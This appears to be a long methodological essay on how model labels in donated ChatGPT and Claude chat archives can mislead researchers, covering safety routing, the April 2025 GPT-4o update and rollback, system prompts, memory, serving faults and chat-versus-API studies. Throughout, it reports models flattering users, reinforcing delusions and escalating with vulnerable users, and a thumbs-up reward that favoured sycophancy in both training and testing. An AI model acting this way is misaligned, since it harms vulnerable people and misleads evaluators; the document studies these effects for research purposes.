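People send GPT-4o 1,000 messages, 200 of them emotional. GPT-4o is sycophantic (it flatters the user or agrees too readily) in 50% of its replies to the emotional messages and 10% of its replies to the other 800. That makes 100 + 80 = 180 sycophantic replies, or 18% of all replies.

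Then OpenAI switches on a router. It sends 150 of the emotional messages to another model, which is sycophantic in 10% of its replies. The people, their messages and GPT-4o have not changed.

| Messages | Model that replies | Replies | Sycophantic replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional, rerouted | The other model | 150 | 15 |
| Emotional, not rerouted | GPT-4o | 50 | 25 |
| All others | GPT-4o | 800 | 80 |

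If replies are grouped by the model that served them, GPT-4o now has 850 replies, of which 105 (12.4%) are sycophantic. If they are grouped by the model requested, GPT-4o has all 1,000, of which 120 (12.0%) are sycophantic. Either way, the rate attributed to GPT-4o has fallen by about a third even though the model has not changed.

The rate by serving model falls because GPT-4o no longer gets most of the messages on which it did worst. The rate by requested model falls because a less sycophantic model now answers those messages. The 12.0% accurately describes what people got when they picked GPT-4o, and the service did improve for them, but it doesn't measure GPT-4o itself. The two results are also too close for a researcher to tell from them which model the slug records.

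Comparing the two models by label would also be misleading. GPT-4o would appear only slightly more sycophantic than the other model (12.4% versus 10%), even though it is sycophantic five times as often on emotional messages.

The usual remedy is to compare GPT-4o's rates on emotional messages alone, but this works only if the rerouted messages were typical emotional messages. In the example they were, so 25 of GPT-4o's replies to the 50 emotional messages it still answers are sycophantic. This is the same 50% rate as before, and the apparent improvement disappears. A safety router, however, would probably pick the most intense messages. Suppose GPT-4o would have been sycophantic in 60% of its replies to the 150 rerouted messages and in 20% of its replies to the 50 that remain. Its rate on all 200 before the router is still 50%, but afterwards its rate on emotional messages appears to drop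 to 20%, even though the model hasn't changed. The comparison misses this because the "emotional" category doesn't separate more intense messages from less intense ones.

OpenAI's own comparisons of GPT-4o and GPT-5 avoid the problem. For the GPT-5 system card, the company gave the models a fixed set of messages and scored the replies for sycophancy, where lower is better. GPT-4o scored 0.145, gpt-5-main 0.052 and gpt-5-thinking 0.040. OpenAI also measured sycophancy in live use through early A/B tests. It was 69% less common with gpt-5-main than with the latest GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users. A/B tests normally assign people to a version at random, so both models should get much the same mix of messages, whereas a router is designed to give them different mixes. These results also make the direction of the invented example plausible, since moving a message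 from GPT-4o to GPT-5 would tend to make the reply less sycophantic.

The size of the effect depends on how many messages the router moves. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* describes the prevalence of such conversations as "very low". If only 20 of the 1,000 messages were emotional and the router moved 15 of them, the rate for GPT-4o would fall from 10.8% to 10.2% on either count, a change few studies could detect. But Lex's examples suggest that messages without distress may also have triggered the router, and some people use ChatGPT mainly for company or roleplay. The effect could be larger in their archives than in the example.

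The people using GPT-4o had changed too. GPT-5 replaced it as the default on 7 August 2025, and Altman said in his post the next day that Plus subscribers could choose to keep using it. Many of the GPT-4o replies from that autumn therefore went to people who had deliberately chosen the model. If those people also wrote to it most personally, an average over all donors would first rise as other users left, then fall as safety routing began.

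### Routing in late 2026

OpenAI has since removed most of the original GPT-5 router for individual subscribers. In March 2026, the menu options became Instant, Thinking and Pro, and the automatic mode became a setting named "Auto-switch to Thinking", according to Devicebase's *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026), a copy of OpenAI's announcement. In August, 9to5Mac reported, Instant and Thinking became two settings of the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for Plus and Pro subscribers. A slider now controls how much the model reasons. On 14 September, OpenAI ended automatic switching from Instant to Thinking on those plans, though ChatGPT "can still switch automatically for safety purposes", according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*.

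An October version of OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* repeats that ChatGPT can still switch models for safety. A November version, updated for newer models, omits that sentence. This is weak evidence that the switching has stopped, since companies shorten help pages for many reasons, and researchers should assume for now that it continues. Neither the release notes nor the October help page names the model that receives the rerouted messages.

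Other kinds of automatic switching remain:

- In Business workspaces, a setting named "Higher intelligence" controls whether ChatGPT adds reasoning on its own while the user has Instant selected.
- On the 200-dollar Pro plan, a user who reaches the weekly limit for GPT-6 Pro moves automatically to GPT-5.6 Thinking at medium effort. On other plans, ChatGPT "may continue with another available model" after a limit on reasoning.
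- In voice chats, ChatGPT can call on GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra when it needs to search or to reason about a harder question.

Automatic routing can switch to a model that isn't in the menu. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4 mini to ChatGPT in March 2026, users couldn't select it, but Enterprise customers could make it the default for automatic routing. A slug in an exported file may therefore be correct even if it matches no model that was in the menu when the reply was written.

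OpenAI may also limit individual accounts, so two people on the same plan could select the same model on the same day and get replies from different ones. In the forum thread *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*, a staff member wrote that the company may temporarily restrict some models because of "account activity", even for paying subscribers, and declined to give details of the checks. In another thread, *Issue: Silent model downgrade / incorrect model routing*, a subscriber claimed that a log of their browser's network traffic showed a 5.5 mini model answering requests for the Pro model. The claim is unverified, but it fits the staff member's explanation.

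The menu name has also become less precise. Since 7 October 2026, "GPT-6" has meant GPT-6 Sol at every effort level except Pro, where it means GPT-6 Astra. Users set to "Latest" moved to GPT-6 automatically, while those who had chosen GPT-5.6 Sol stayed on it. OpenAI's release notes list GPT-6 Luna as the model for free users from 8 October, but its help page still listed GPT-5.6 Luna in November. The rollout may have been slow, or one of the pages may be wrong, so the date of a free user's message isn't enough to establish the model. The slug on the reply is better evidence than either page.

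Claude's archives appear to have no model field, so they can't show whether Anthropic's service also changes models when a safety filter is triggered. An abrupt change of tone in a Claude history might reflect a switch of models, but a researcher would need Anthropic's documentation from the date of the chat to investigate further.

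## Updates to a model that keeps its name

Even when no router is involved and the user gets the model they picked, the reply can come from a different version than the one they had the week before. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the best case to study. OpenAI published two explanations of what went wrong, journalists interviewed employees, and the new version was in general use for only a few days, so we can ask almost hour by hour which version of GPT-4o wrote a reply.

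### What changed in training

The update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback and memory and to add fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

OpenAI explains the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal more fully than the other changes. The signal is useful in training because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong with a reply, but users also tend to reward replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI does not say what that primary signal measured.

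OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first and simpler of the two explanations, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, gave a different explanation in a post quoted by Willison (2025), writing that the company had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". The original system prompt told the model, among other things, to adapt to the user over the course of the conversation.

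For anyone reading model labels, the distinction is between a new snapshot and new instructions for an existing one. Both probably contributed to the sycophancy, but the weights seem to have been the larger problem, since OpenAI replaced the prompt first and then withdrew the whole version anyway. According to The Decoder, former Microsoft executive Mikhail Parakhin similarly argued at the time that once training has made a model sycophantic, the behaviour is in the weights and a prompt can't simply switch it off.

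### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI checked candidate versions of GPT-4o in four main ways:

- Offline evaluations ran the model on prepared test sets for maths, coding, chat performance and personality.
- Safety evaluations looked mostly at harm that a malicious user could cause, and at high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health.
- In spot checks, which staff called "vibe checks", experienced employees talked to the model and judged how it felt.
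- A/B tests gave the candidate to a small number of users and compared their thumbs, their preferences between two replies, and how much they used ChatGPT.

The offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of the tests that OpenAI required before a launch tracked sycophancy. The A/B tests also looked good, and OpenAI says only that they lacked the right signals. A more specific weakness is that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were both a reward in training and a measure in the test. A model that has learned to earn thumbs-up ratings will do well on a test that counts them, whether or not its replies have improved.

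*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how the company chose the version. The New York Times investigation is based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers made many candidates, kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety, and tested those on users. Users preferred the replies of one candidate, which employees called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

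The spot checks came closest to catching the problem, but accounts differ. OpenAI wrote that some testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal test result. The employees' account makes the launch look more like a decision than an oversight. OpenAI does not dispute that it had to decide between its testers' doubts and good numbers. It went with the numbers and later called this "the wrong call".

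A/B tests also affect the archives because they put unreleased versions into ordinary people's accounts, including versions that lose the comparison and never launch. OpenAI has not published the dates of the April tests or the share of users in them. It had about 500 million weekly users at the time, so a test on one in a thousand would have reached 500,000 people.

### The dates of the GPT-4o updates

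OpenAI's count of five major updates is hard to match to its model release notes. Up to the end of April 2025, the notes have six entries that announce a general update to GPT-4o.

| Date of the entry | What OpenAI mentioned |
|---|---|
| 12 August 2024 | No specific change, only that users tended to prefer the new version |
| 3 September 2024 | Better use of uploaded files, better at updating memory |
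| 20 November 2024 | More natural writing, better use of uploaded files (paid plans) |
| 29 January 2025 | More recent knowledge, better at images, maths and science, more emojis |
| 27 March 2025 | Better at detailed instructions and coding, clearer style, fewer emojis |
| 25 April 2025 | Different timing for saving memories, better at science and maths, "subtle changes" to how it responds |

OpenAI doesn't identify the five. It was counting updates "focused on changes to personality and helpfulness", so it may have left out the September one, which was about files and memory. Or it may have meant five updates before the April one. Another entry, from 3 October 2024, could bring the total to seven. It describes training GPT-4o to work with canvas, a feature for editing text and code alongside the chat. Canvas began as a beta and reached all users on 10 December, but it is unclear from the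 notes whether everyone's GPT-4o got new weights that day.

The dates are only approximate. In August 2024, the ChatGPT account on X announced that a new GPT-4o had been out "since last week", and the release notes entry came later, according to VentureBeat. Some replies from the days before 12 August therefore came from the new version. The November entry announces the update for paid plans, and no entry gives a date for free users, so two "gpt-4o" replies from December 2024 could come from different versions if one account was free.

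### Six days in April

OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April, the day after it began. It added an entry to the release notes that day, and Altman posted on X, "we updated GPT-4o today!" (Neowin, 2025). OpenAI monitored usage and feedback over the next two days. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should, and late that night it changed the system prompt.

OpenAI began the rollback on Monday 28 April but gives no hour. In a Tuesday post reproduced in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025), Altman wrote that it had begun "last night", which suggests Monday evening. He added that the rollback was complete for free users and that paying users would follow, "hopefully later today". Fortune places the post on Tuesday afternoon. By late Tuesday, all users had the older version, according to Engadget's *OpenAI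 rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo*. This fits OpenAI's figure of around 24 hours for the whole rollback, which it spread out to keep the service stable.

Sources disagree about which older version came back. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, identifies it as gpt-4o-2024-11-20, the November snapshot in the API. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was a late-March version that employees called GG. The late-March version is much more likely because OpenAI wrote that it had returned to the "previous" GPT-4o, and the November version was two updates older than that one. The November snapshot was a dated version that developers could look up, so it would have been easy to name by mistake.

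If the March version, GG, came back, replies from May 2025 are a poor baseline for GPT-4o without the sycophancy. Altman had complained that the "last couple of" updates made the model too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among them. OpenAI kept GG to preserve the March gains in maths, science and coding. A researcher who compares the April version with its replacement is comparing a very sycophantic model with a somewhat sycophantic one, and will probably find a smaller difference than if they compared it with a version from, say, the previous autumn.

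### Dating eight replies

Suppose an archive holds eight replies from that week, all with the slug "gpt-4o". The table gives the version that most likely wrote each reply. The "March version" is the one OpenAI used before the update and later restored, and the "April version" is the updated one it withdrew. The second column converts the timestamps to San Francisco time, seven hours behind UTC in April. OpenAI is based there but does not state a time zone for its dates.

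| Time in the archive (UTC) | In San Francisco | Version | How sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 April, 18:00 | Wednesday, 11:00 | March | Very likely |
| 25 April, 03:00 | Thursday, 20:00 | March or April | Cannot tell |
| 26 April, 03:00 | Friday, 20:00 | April | Likely |
| 26 April, 20:00 | Saturday, 13:00 | April, original prompt | Nearly certain |
| 28 April, 05:00 | Sunday, 22:00 | April, either prompt | Version very likely, prompt unknown |
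| 28 April, 20:00 | Monday, 13:00 | April, new prompt | Likely |
| 30 April, 01:00 | Tuesday, 18:00 | Free account: March. Paid account: either | Very likely if free, cannot tell if paid |
| 30 April, 20:00 | Wednesday, 13:00 | March | Very likely |

The shared slug is an inference, since nobody seems to have published an export from that week. The inference is fairly safe for the two released versions, because the menu name did not change and the forum record with "gpt-4o" on an image message dates from September 2024, several updates earlier. It is less safe for the test candidates, which OpenAI could have labelled differently.

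The reply of 23 April would come from another version only if the account was in a test. That is improbable for any one person, but a study with many donors could well include someone who was in a test. If one user in a thousand was in a test, a study with 300 donors would have about a 26% chance of including at least one of them.

The reply from Thursday evening was sent during the rollout, so its timestamp can't establish which version wrote it. OpenAI has not said who got the new version first or how quickly the share of users with it grew. Two people could have asked the same question at the same minute and reached different versions. For a reply from Friday evening, the April version is the better guess, but OpenAI says only that it finished the rollout on Friday, and it may have finished late that night.

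A program that uses only the UTC date would assign the reply sent at 05:00 UTC on 28 April to Monday, the day of the rollback, and might attribute it to the March version. But it was still Sunday evening in San Francisco, and the rollback was probably about a day away. OpenAI may or may not have changed the system prompt by then.

The account type matters for the reply at 01:00 UTC on 30 April, because OpenAI moved free users back first. A research team would need to ask donors which plan they had in April 2025, because their current plan may be different.

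#### Which replies to keep

A study that wants no doubtful replies has to allow for both time zones. If OpenAI's "Friday" was a Friday in UTC, it ended at midnight UTC. If it was a Friday in San Francisco, it ended at 07:00 UTC on Saturday. Taking the earliest possible start and the latest possible end of each change gives three periods:

- Rollout, version uncertain: 00:00 UTC on 24 April to 07:00 UTC on 26 April, or 55 hours.
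- April version for everyone: 07:00 UTC on 26 April to 00:00 UTC on 28 April, or 41 hours.
- Rollback, version uncertain: 00:00 UTC on 28 April to 07:00 UTC on 30 April, or 55 hours.

This is deliberately strict. Judging by Altman's "last night", most of Monday probably belongs to the April version too, and a researcher short of data could include it and say so. But if OpenAI's "late Sunday night" was in UTC, the last few hours of the 41 could already have the new system prompt.

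The strict period also falls almost entirely on a weekend, when people presumably ask ChatGPT less about work and more about cooking, travel and personal trouble. Comparing those 41 hours with the whole preceding fortnight would mix the effect of the new version with the effect of the weekend. A better comparison would be the same hours on the four weekends after the March update. Few donors will have had many conversations in 41 hours, so the April version is hard to study from archives, even though it is the most famous GPT-4o update and one of the best dated.

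#### After the rollback

OpenAI restored the March version but has not said whether it kept the Sunday system prompt, went back to the old one or wrote a new one. It was also testing new fixes for sycophancy, so some accounts may have had another version by Wednesday.

Saved memories are another possible difference. The April update changed when GPT-4o saved them, and OpenAI did not mention deleting the memories saved during the update in either of its explanations. If they stayed, the March version had different memories to draw from on 30 April than on 23 April. If someone began a conversation on the Saturday and continued it on the Wednesday, the restored model could also still read the flattering replies.

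The users whose chats carry the "gpt-4o" label also changed. OpenAI's ChatGPT release notes had announced that GPT-4o would fully replace GPT-4 in ChatGPT on 30 April. From that day on, the "gpt-4o" replies include answers to people who had preferred GPT-4 until then. This change came within a day or so of the end of the rollback, so either could explain a difference between the last week of April and the first week of May.

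### The promise to announce subtle changes

OpenAI admitted that it had communicated the April update badly. It had not announced the update because it expected the changes to be fairly subtle, and the release notes did not contain enough information. Altman's post and the release note both appeared on the day the rollout finished, when some users had already had the new version for a day. The note described the model as "more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes". Users who read it would have known to look for better maths, but would have had no warning about flattery.

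On 2 May 2025, the company promised to treat behaviour problems, such as hallucination, deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy to its pre-launch evaluations and sometimes let volunteers try a version first. The important promise for people who work with archives was to announce updates to ChatGPT's models proactively, "whether 'subtle' or not", and to explain their known limitations.

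OpenAI's disclosures in the first months were mostly encouraging. On 12 May, it disclosed a change to GPT-4o's system instructions that was meant only to make the model call the image tool more reliably. Its June entries on voice and search listed specific known limitations, such as that the voice update could produce sounds resembling adverts or background music and that the search update could make replies longer. Its 15 August announcement about GPT-5 was very close to what it had promised. OpenAI said it was making the model warmer, with small acknowledgements such as "Good question", described the differences as subtle, and reported that its internal tests showed no increase in sycophancy.

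The clearest exception came five weeks after the promise. On 6 June 2025, OpenAI announced that it was rolling back a snapshot of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, because its automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags. It had deployed the snapshot less than a week earlier to improve the length of the model's replies. There is no entry for the deployment, so o4-mini had new weights under its old name for several days, and users learned of the update only when OpenAI withdrew it. The announcement doesn't give the deployment date, so nobody outside the company can date the change exactly.

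OpenAI took longer to disclose its accidental cut to GPT-5.2 Thinking's thinking time in January 2026. It made the cut on 10 January, together with two deliberate ones, and disclosed all three 25 days later, along with a further small cut from the day before. In the same entry, OpenAI said that it adjusts default thinking times "periodically", which suggests that it has made other adjustments without giving them their own entries. OpenAI might argue that its promise about model updates did not cover these changes because they were to a setting and not to the weights, but that distinction would have mattered little to a user whose answers got worse.

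Most updates to the fast models in 2026 got an entry, usually a short one. On 16 March, OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.3 Instant had a better tone in follow-ups and fewer teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe". On 28 May, it described GPT-5.5 Instant as easier to read, more natural and better paced. Neither entry has a section on known limitations. Entries like these are enough to date a change and give a rough idea of its direction, but they describe the changes OpenAI intended, as the entry of 25 April 2025 did.

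Anyone who checks these records also needs to read both the ChatGPT release notes and the model release notes, because each omits at least one change that OpenAI disclosed in the other. The model release notes leave out the August 2025 change to GPT-5's personality, and the ChatGPT release notes leave out the o4-mini rollback.

The two lists can't be used to estimate how often OpenAI updates a model silently, because the only silent updates they include are ones that went wrong. The o4-mini snapshot has an entry because it failed. If it had worked, there might have been no entry, and "o4-mini" replies from before and after the change would look as though they came from one model. A month with no entry in either list is therefore only weak evidence that a model stayed the same.

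## Changes in prompt, memory, interface and serving

Two replies from the same model snapshot can differ because of the system prompt, saved memories, tools, reasoning effort or the software that runs the model. This would be true even if OpenAI published the exact hour of every update, so that a researcher could identify the snapshot behind each reply. An archive contains traces of only some of these factors.

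### System prompts

One new sentence in a system prompt can change many replies on the same day. On 19 November 2025, Anthropic added an instruction to the prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 telling Claude that it need not apologise to people who are unnecessarily rude and could insist on kindness (reproduced in Willison, 2025). The model names stayed the same. In an archive that spans that date, Claude might apologise less after the change to a user who was just as angry as before.

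Neither ChatGPT's nor Claude's exports appear to have a field for the version of the system prompt. We know about the patch to GPT-4o's prompt on 27 April 2025 only because OpenAI disclosed it. Anthropic publishes dated prompts for Claude, and its index to them, *System prompts*, explains that updates to the prompts in the web, desktop and mobile apps do not apply to the API. Some models have several dated entries. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) has one from 9 November 2026, months after that model's release.

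Willison turned the published prompts into a dated history and compared the February 2026 prompt for Opus 4.6 with the April prompt for Opus 4.7. The new model arrived with a new prompt, so a difference between the two models' replies in the app could come from the model or the prompt. Two entries for the same model are more useful to a researcher because the prompt changed under the same model name.

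The dates can also help rule out a prompt change. If Claude's manner changed six weeks after the nearest entry, a change to the published prompt is an unlikely cause. But by late November 2026 the index had a caveat that, for current models, Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use unpublished versions. A copy of the index from a month earlier had no such caveat, so anyone who relied on the published prompts then may not have known that an unpublished version could have changed.

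Anthropic's published prompts have other gaps. Willison (2025), in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, noted that Anthropic had left out the prompts for Claude's tools. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, reports that Anthropic also publishes no prompts for Claude Code, its programming tool, or for Claude Cowork. The dated history may be incomplete too. Willison's description of the Haiku 4.5 page mentions an original prompt from October 2025 and an update from January 2026, but not the November change about rude users, though he may have just picked two examples.

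A researcher would still have to know which model's prompt to look up, and Claude's exports don't appear to name the model.

### Memory

If ChatGPT has saved a note that someone is lonely, it might answer a question about weekend plans more gently than it would have before saving the note.

Unlike the system prompt, memory updates can be traced in ChatGPT's exports, as *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* describes. ChatGPT saves memories with a tool named "bio", and an update leaves a message from that tool with the text "model set context updated". Following the parent fields from that message leads first to ChatGPT's message calling the tool, which contains the memory itself, and then to the user's message that prompted it.

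The team found 2,050 of these updates in the exports of 65 of its 80 donors. Only 84 (4%) followed a message with an explicit request, which the team detected by searching for words such as "remember", "save" and "forget". ChatGPT made the rest without being asked, so a researcher can't rely on donors to recall when their memory changed. About half of the entries (52%) described a person's wishes, feelings, beliefs or other mental states, which could plausibly affect the tone of later replies. A few rested on thin evidence, such as "User likes Nirvana", which ChatGPT saved after someone asked for bands like Nirvana.

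A researcher can use this trail to count the memories that ChatGPT had saved before a given reply. Someone who finds that GPT-4o grew warmer could check whether the change was larger for donors with many new memories than for donors with none.

However, these messages show only when ChatGPT saved a memory, not which memories the model received with a later reply. Users can also review and delete memories. If a user deletes the chat in which ChatGPT saved a memory, the message recording it disappears from the export, but the memory may remain.

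It is less clear how much saved memories change replies. The team compared the original replies to 36 queries that had triggered memories with new ones generated without the earlier conversation. It concluded that leaving out the conversation made little difference to the replies' meaning. But the comparison tested the effect of the conversation, not of memories saved elsewhere, and a measure of meaning could miss a change in warmth.

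Claude also has a memory. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* for August 2026, it is on by default for individual accounts, free or paid, and off by default for Team and Enterprise organisations. A comparison of personal and workplace accounts may therefore also compare Claude with memory to Claude without it.

### Tools and reasoning effort

Tools change a reply by giving the model extra material, such as search results or a program's output. In ChatGPT exports, messages from a tool usually show that it ran. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* lists several tools besides "bio", including ones for running Python code, searching files and making images.

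Tools that were available but unused are harder to detect. Claude chats with web search turned on use an unpublished system prompt, so the setting could change a reply even if Claude never searched. Anthropic's published prompt for Opus 5 lists web search, deep research and code execution as features that people can turn on or off. A Claude export doesn't appear to record those settings.

The slug can distinguish a Thinking model from an Instant one, but a slug like "gpt-5-5-thinking" doesn't show the level of reasoning effort. When OpenAI accidentally cut GPT-5.2 Thinking's thinking time in January 2026, a label of that kind would not have changed. The length of the model's reasoning might be a rough guide to effort, but some exports from summer 2026 left the reasoning out.

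### Serving software

Serving software sends each request to a server, runs the model there and picks each token from the probabilities the model calculates. Faults in this software can make a model's replies worse even when its weights stay the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three such faults, which overlapped in August and September 2025.

The most widespread problem began on 5 August, when some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for a much longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). This affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the problem worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least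 one message misrouted.

A small share of misrouted messages can affect a large share of people. If 0.8% of messages are misrouted at random, someone who sends 45 messages has about a 30% chance of being affected. But Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so follow-up messages were likely to go to the same wrong server. Some people therefore had long runs of poor replies while others noticed nothing. In a donation study, misrouting might degrade one donor's whole conversation but barely change the average over thousands of replies.

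The chance of a degraded reply from Sonnet 4 on a given day also depended on which company's platform a person used. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud platform but stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

The other two faults affected how Claude picked tokens:

- From 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies, or obvious errors into code. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.
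- A change to the token-picking code, deployed on 26 August, exposed a bug that could drop the most probable token. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in Opus 3. It could not reproduce it in Sonnet 4, but withdrew the change there as a precaution.

Stray Thai characters are easy to find in an archive, but a misrouted reply is only worse in quality, and nothing in a Claude export would identify it as misrouted. Even an accurate model label wouldn't help, because it would have been "Claude Sonnet 4" throughout.

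Anthropic also had trouble finding the faults. Users began to complain in early August, but the complaints looked like ordinary variation until late in the month. The company's evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

Public incident records help with dates, but they can start after the problem does. *Model output quality* (2025), an incident entry on Anthropic's status page, reported on 12 September that the company had found the causes and deployed mitigations. Anthropic closed the incident on 17 September. The postmortem gives the date the misrouting began.

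### The same model in the chat window and the API

The chat interface combines these parts, while the API omits some of them or lets developers set them. Comparing the two can therefore help measure how much everything around the model affects its replies.

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for GPT-4o and GPT-5 Instant in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*. Another language model, Kimi K2, simulated an impressionable user who was drawn to conspiracies, had signs of mania or wanted to explore strange theories. The team used each of 14 opening messages with both models in both settings, producing 56 conversations of 20 turns each.

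Research assistants pasted the messages into the chat interface by hand. They used new Plus accounts and temporary chats so that earlier conversations would not affect later ones. For the API, the team used "chatgpt-4o-latest" and "gpt-5-chat-latest", names that OpenAI provides for the models in ChatGPT.

Two research assistants graded every reply for four negative behaviours (sycophancy, escalation, delusion reinforcement and harmful advice) and four positive ones (pushback, de-escalation, redirection and referral to outside help). They gave each instance a strength from 1 to 3. A reply could contain several instances, so its total could be well above 3. These are some of the average scores per turn:

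| Behaviour | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, chat | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All negative behaviours | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| All positive behaviours | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |
| Delusion reinforcement | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Sycophancy | 1.98 | 1.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Referral to outside help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

GPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than in the chat window. With only 14 conversations in each group, the averages are imprecise, but the gap in negative behaviours is about 2.7 times its standard error (treating the groups as independent), so it is unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-5's gap is less than half its standard error, which is no evidence of a difference. Most of GPT-4o's gap came from delusion reinforcement. Its sycophancy scores, which here measured open praise, were similar in the API and the chat window.

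The grading adds more uncertainty. The two assistants' scores correlated at only 0.41 for individual behaviours, and at 0.52 for the positive and negative totals. They agreed particularly poorly on harmful advice (0.09) and sycophancy (0.21). The ordering of the four groups is more reliable than any single score, because the main results were the same whether either assistant or GPT-5 did the grading.

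#### Was it GPT-4o in the chat window?

Kirgis and colleagues list several possible reasons for the gap, including system prompts, tools, safety filters and different post-training. They also mention OpenAI's safety routing, which had no known equivalent in the API. Safety routing was already active in early October 2025, when the API tests took place. If the chat tests took place around the same time, GPT-5 may have written some of the "GPT-4o" replies.

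Some of the results fit this explanation. In the chat window, GPT-4o referred the user to outside help about 40 times as often as through the API, and almost exactly as often as GPT-5 did. Its positive behaviours outweighed the negative ones in three of the five conversations about mania or psychosis, but in none of the five about conspiracies, where a distress filter would have less to detect. One assistant noted that GPT-4o had recommended professional help early in a conversation and then suddenly started to escalate around the seventh turn.

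This is only a guess, since a system prompt about mental health could produce a similar pattern. The "Used GPT-5" notes under the replies would be a good check. If the guess is right, part of the gap between chat and API came from comparing two different models, and GPT-4o itself was worse in the chat window than its score suggests.

GPT-4o reinforced delusions and escalated more through the API at the start of the conversations, but the two settings had converged after about turn 15. Comparing short chats could therefore show a large difference that would not appear in long ones.

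#### A larger test with four companies' models

Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on single questions and collected 57,000 replies. They used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong.

One test used 1,000 posts whose writers the forum had judged to be at fault. A language model checked the replies for three kinds of sycophancy: validating the writer, softening criticism, and accepting the writer's framing. A separate test for moral sycophancy used 1,000 pairs of posts that described the same conflict from opposite sides. A model counted as sycophantic if it told both sides that they were not in the wrong. Klem and Peters sent each prompt once through the API at its default settings and three times through the chat interface,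 always in a new conversation.

| Model | All four kinds, API | All four kinds, chat | Moral, API | Moral, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63.6% | 81.6% | 20.4% | 44.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 63.8% | 22.1% | 38.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.1% | 57.4% | 11.1% | 20.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 60.5% | 82.3% | 43.0% |

Three of the four models were more sycophantic in the chat interface. The largest increase in odds was in ChatGPT's acceptance of the user's framing, which rose from 62.8% to about 93% (odds ratio 7.56). DeepSeek's moral sycophancy fell by almost half. Klem and Peters suggest that a Chinese emphasis on social harmony may partly explain this, but culture alone can't explain why the two versions differ, because the same company offers both.

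The moral results are the most reliable because they only require comparing two verdicts, with no judge. A language model judged the other three kinds, and its labels agreed rather weakly with those of two human annotators who checked 100 replies. It labeled 53% of those replies as accepting the user's framing, while the annotators labeled 31% and 36% that way. The exact rates are therefore doubtful, but the differences between chat and API are less affected, unless the judge made different mistakes in the two settings.

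For 15 of the 16 combinations of model and behaviour, all three rounds in the chat interface led to the same conclusion about whether there was a difference. When Klem and Peters set the temperature, which controls the randomness of the replies, to zero in the API tests, their conclusions also stayed the same for the three models that allowed this setting.

Klem and Peters could not identify the cause, however, because they could not control ChatGPT's reasoning effort or switch off parts of a chat interface one at a time. OpenAI also changed ChatGPT's default model from GPT-5.3 Instant to GPT-5.5 Instant on 5 May 2026, between the two tests. They then had their program select GPT-5.3 explicitly. Otherwise, their ChatGPT results would have mixed two models.

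GPT-4o behaved better in the chat window in one study, while three of the four newer models were more sycophantic there in the other. Both results can hold, because one study followed long conversations about delusions and the other asked for advice about everyday conflicts. But there is no standard correction for predicting chat behavior from API results, so anyone who replays old prompts through an API has to allow for an error of unknown size and direction.

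### GPT-5's reversal between August and October 2025

Kirgis and colleagues also compared their API results with SpiralBench's mid-August 2025 run of the same 14 opening messages, made shortly after GPT-5's launch. SpiralBench is the benchmark on which they based their study. GPT-4o's results were roughly the same in both runs, but GPT-5's reversed even though the name "gpt-5-chat-latest" had not changed. In August, GPT-5's negative behaviours outweighed its positive ones by about ten to one, and by early October the positive ones outweighed the negative by a similar order of magnitude.

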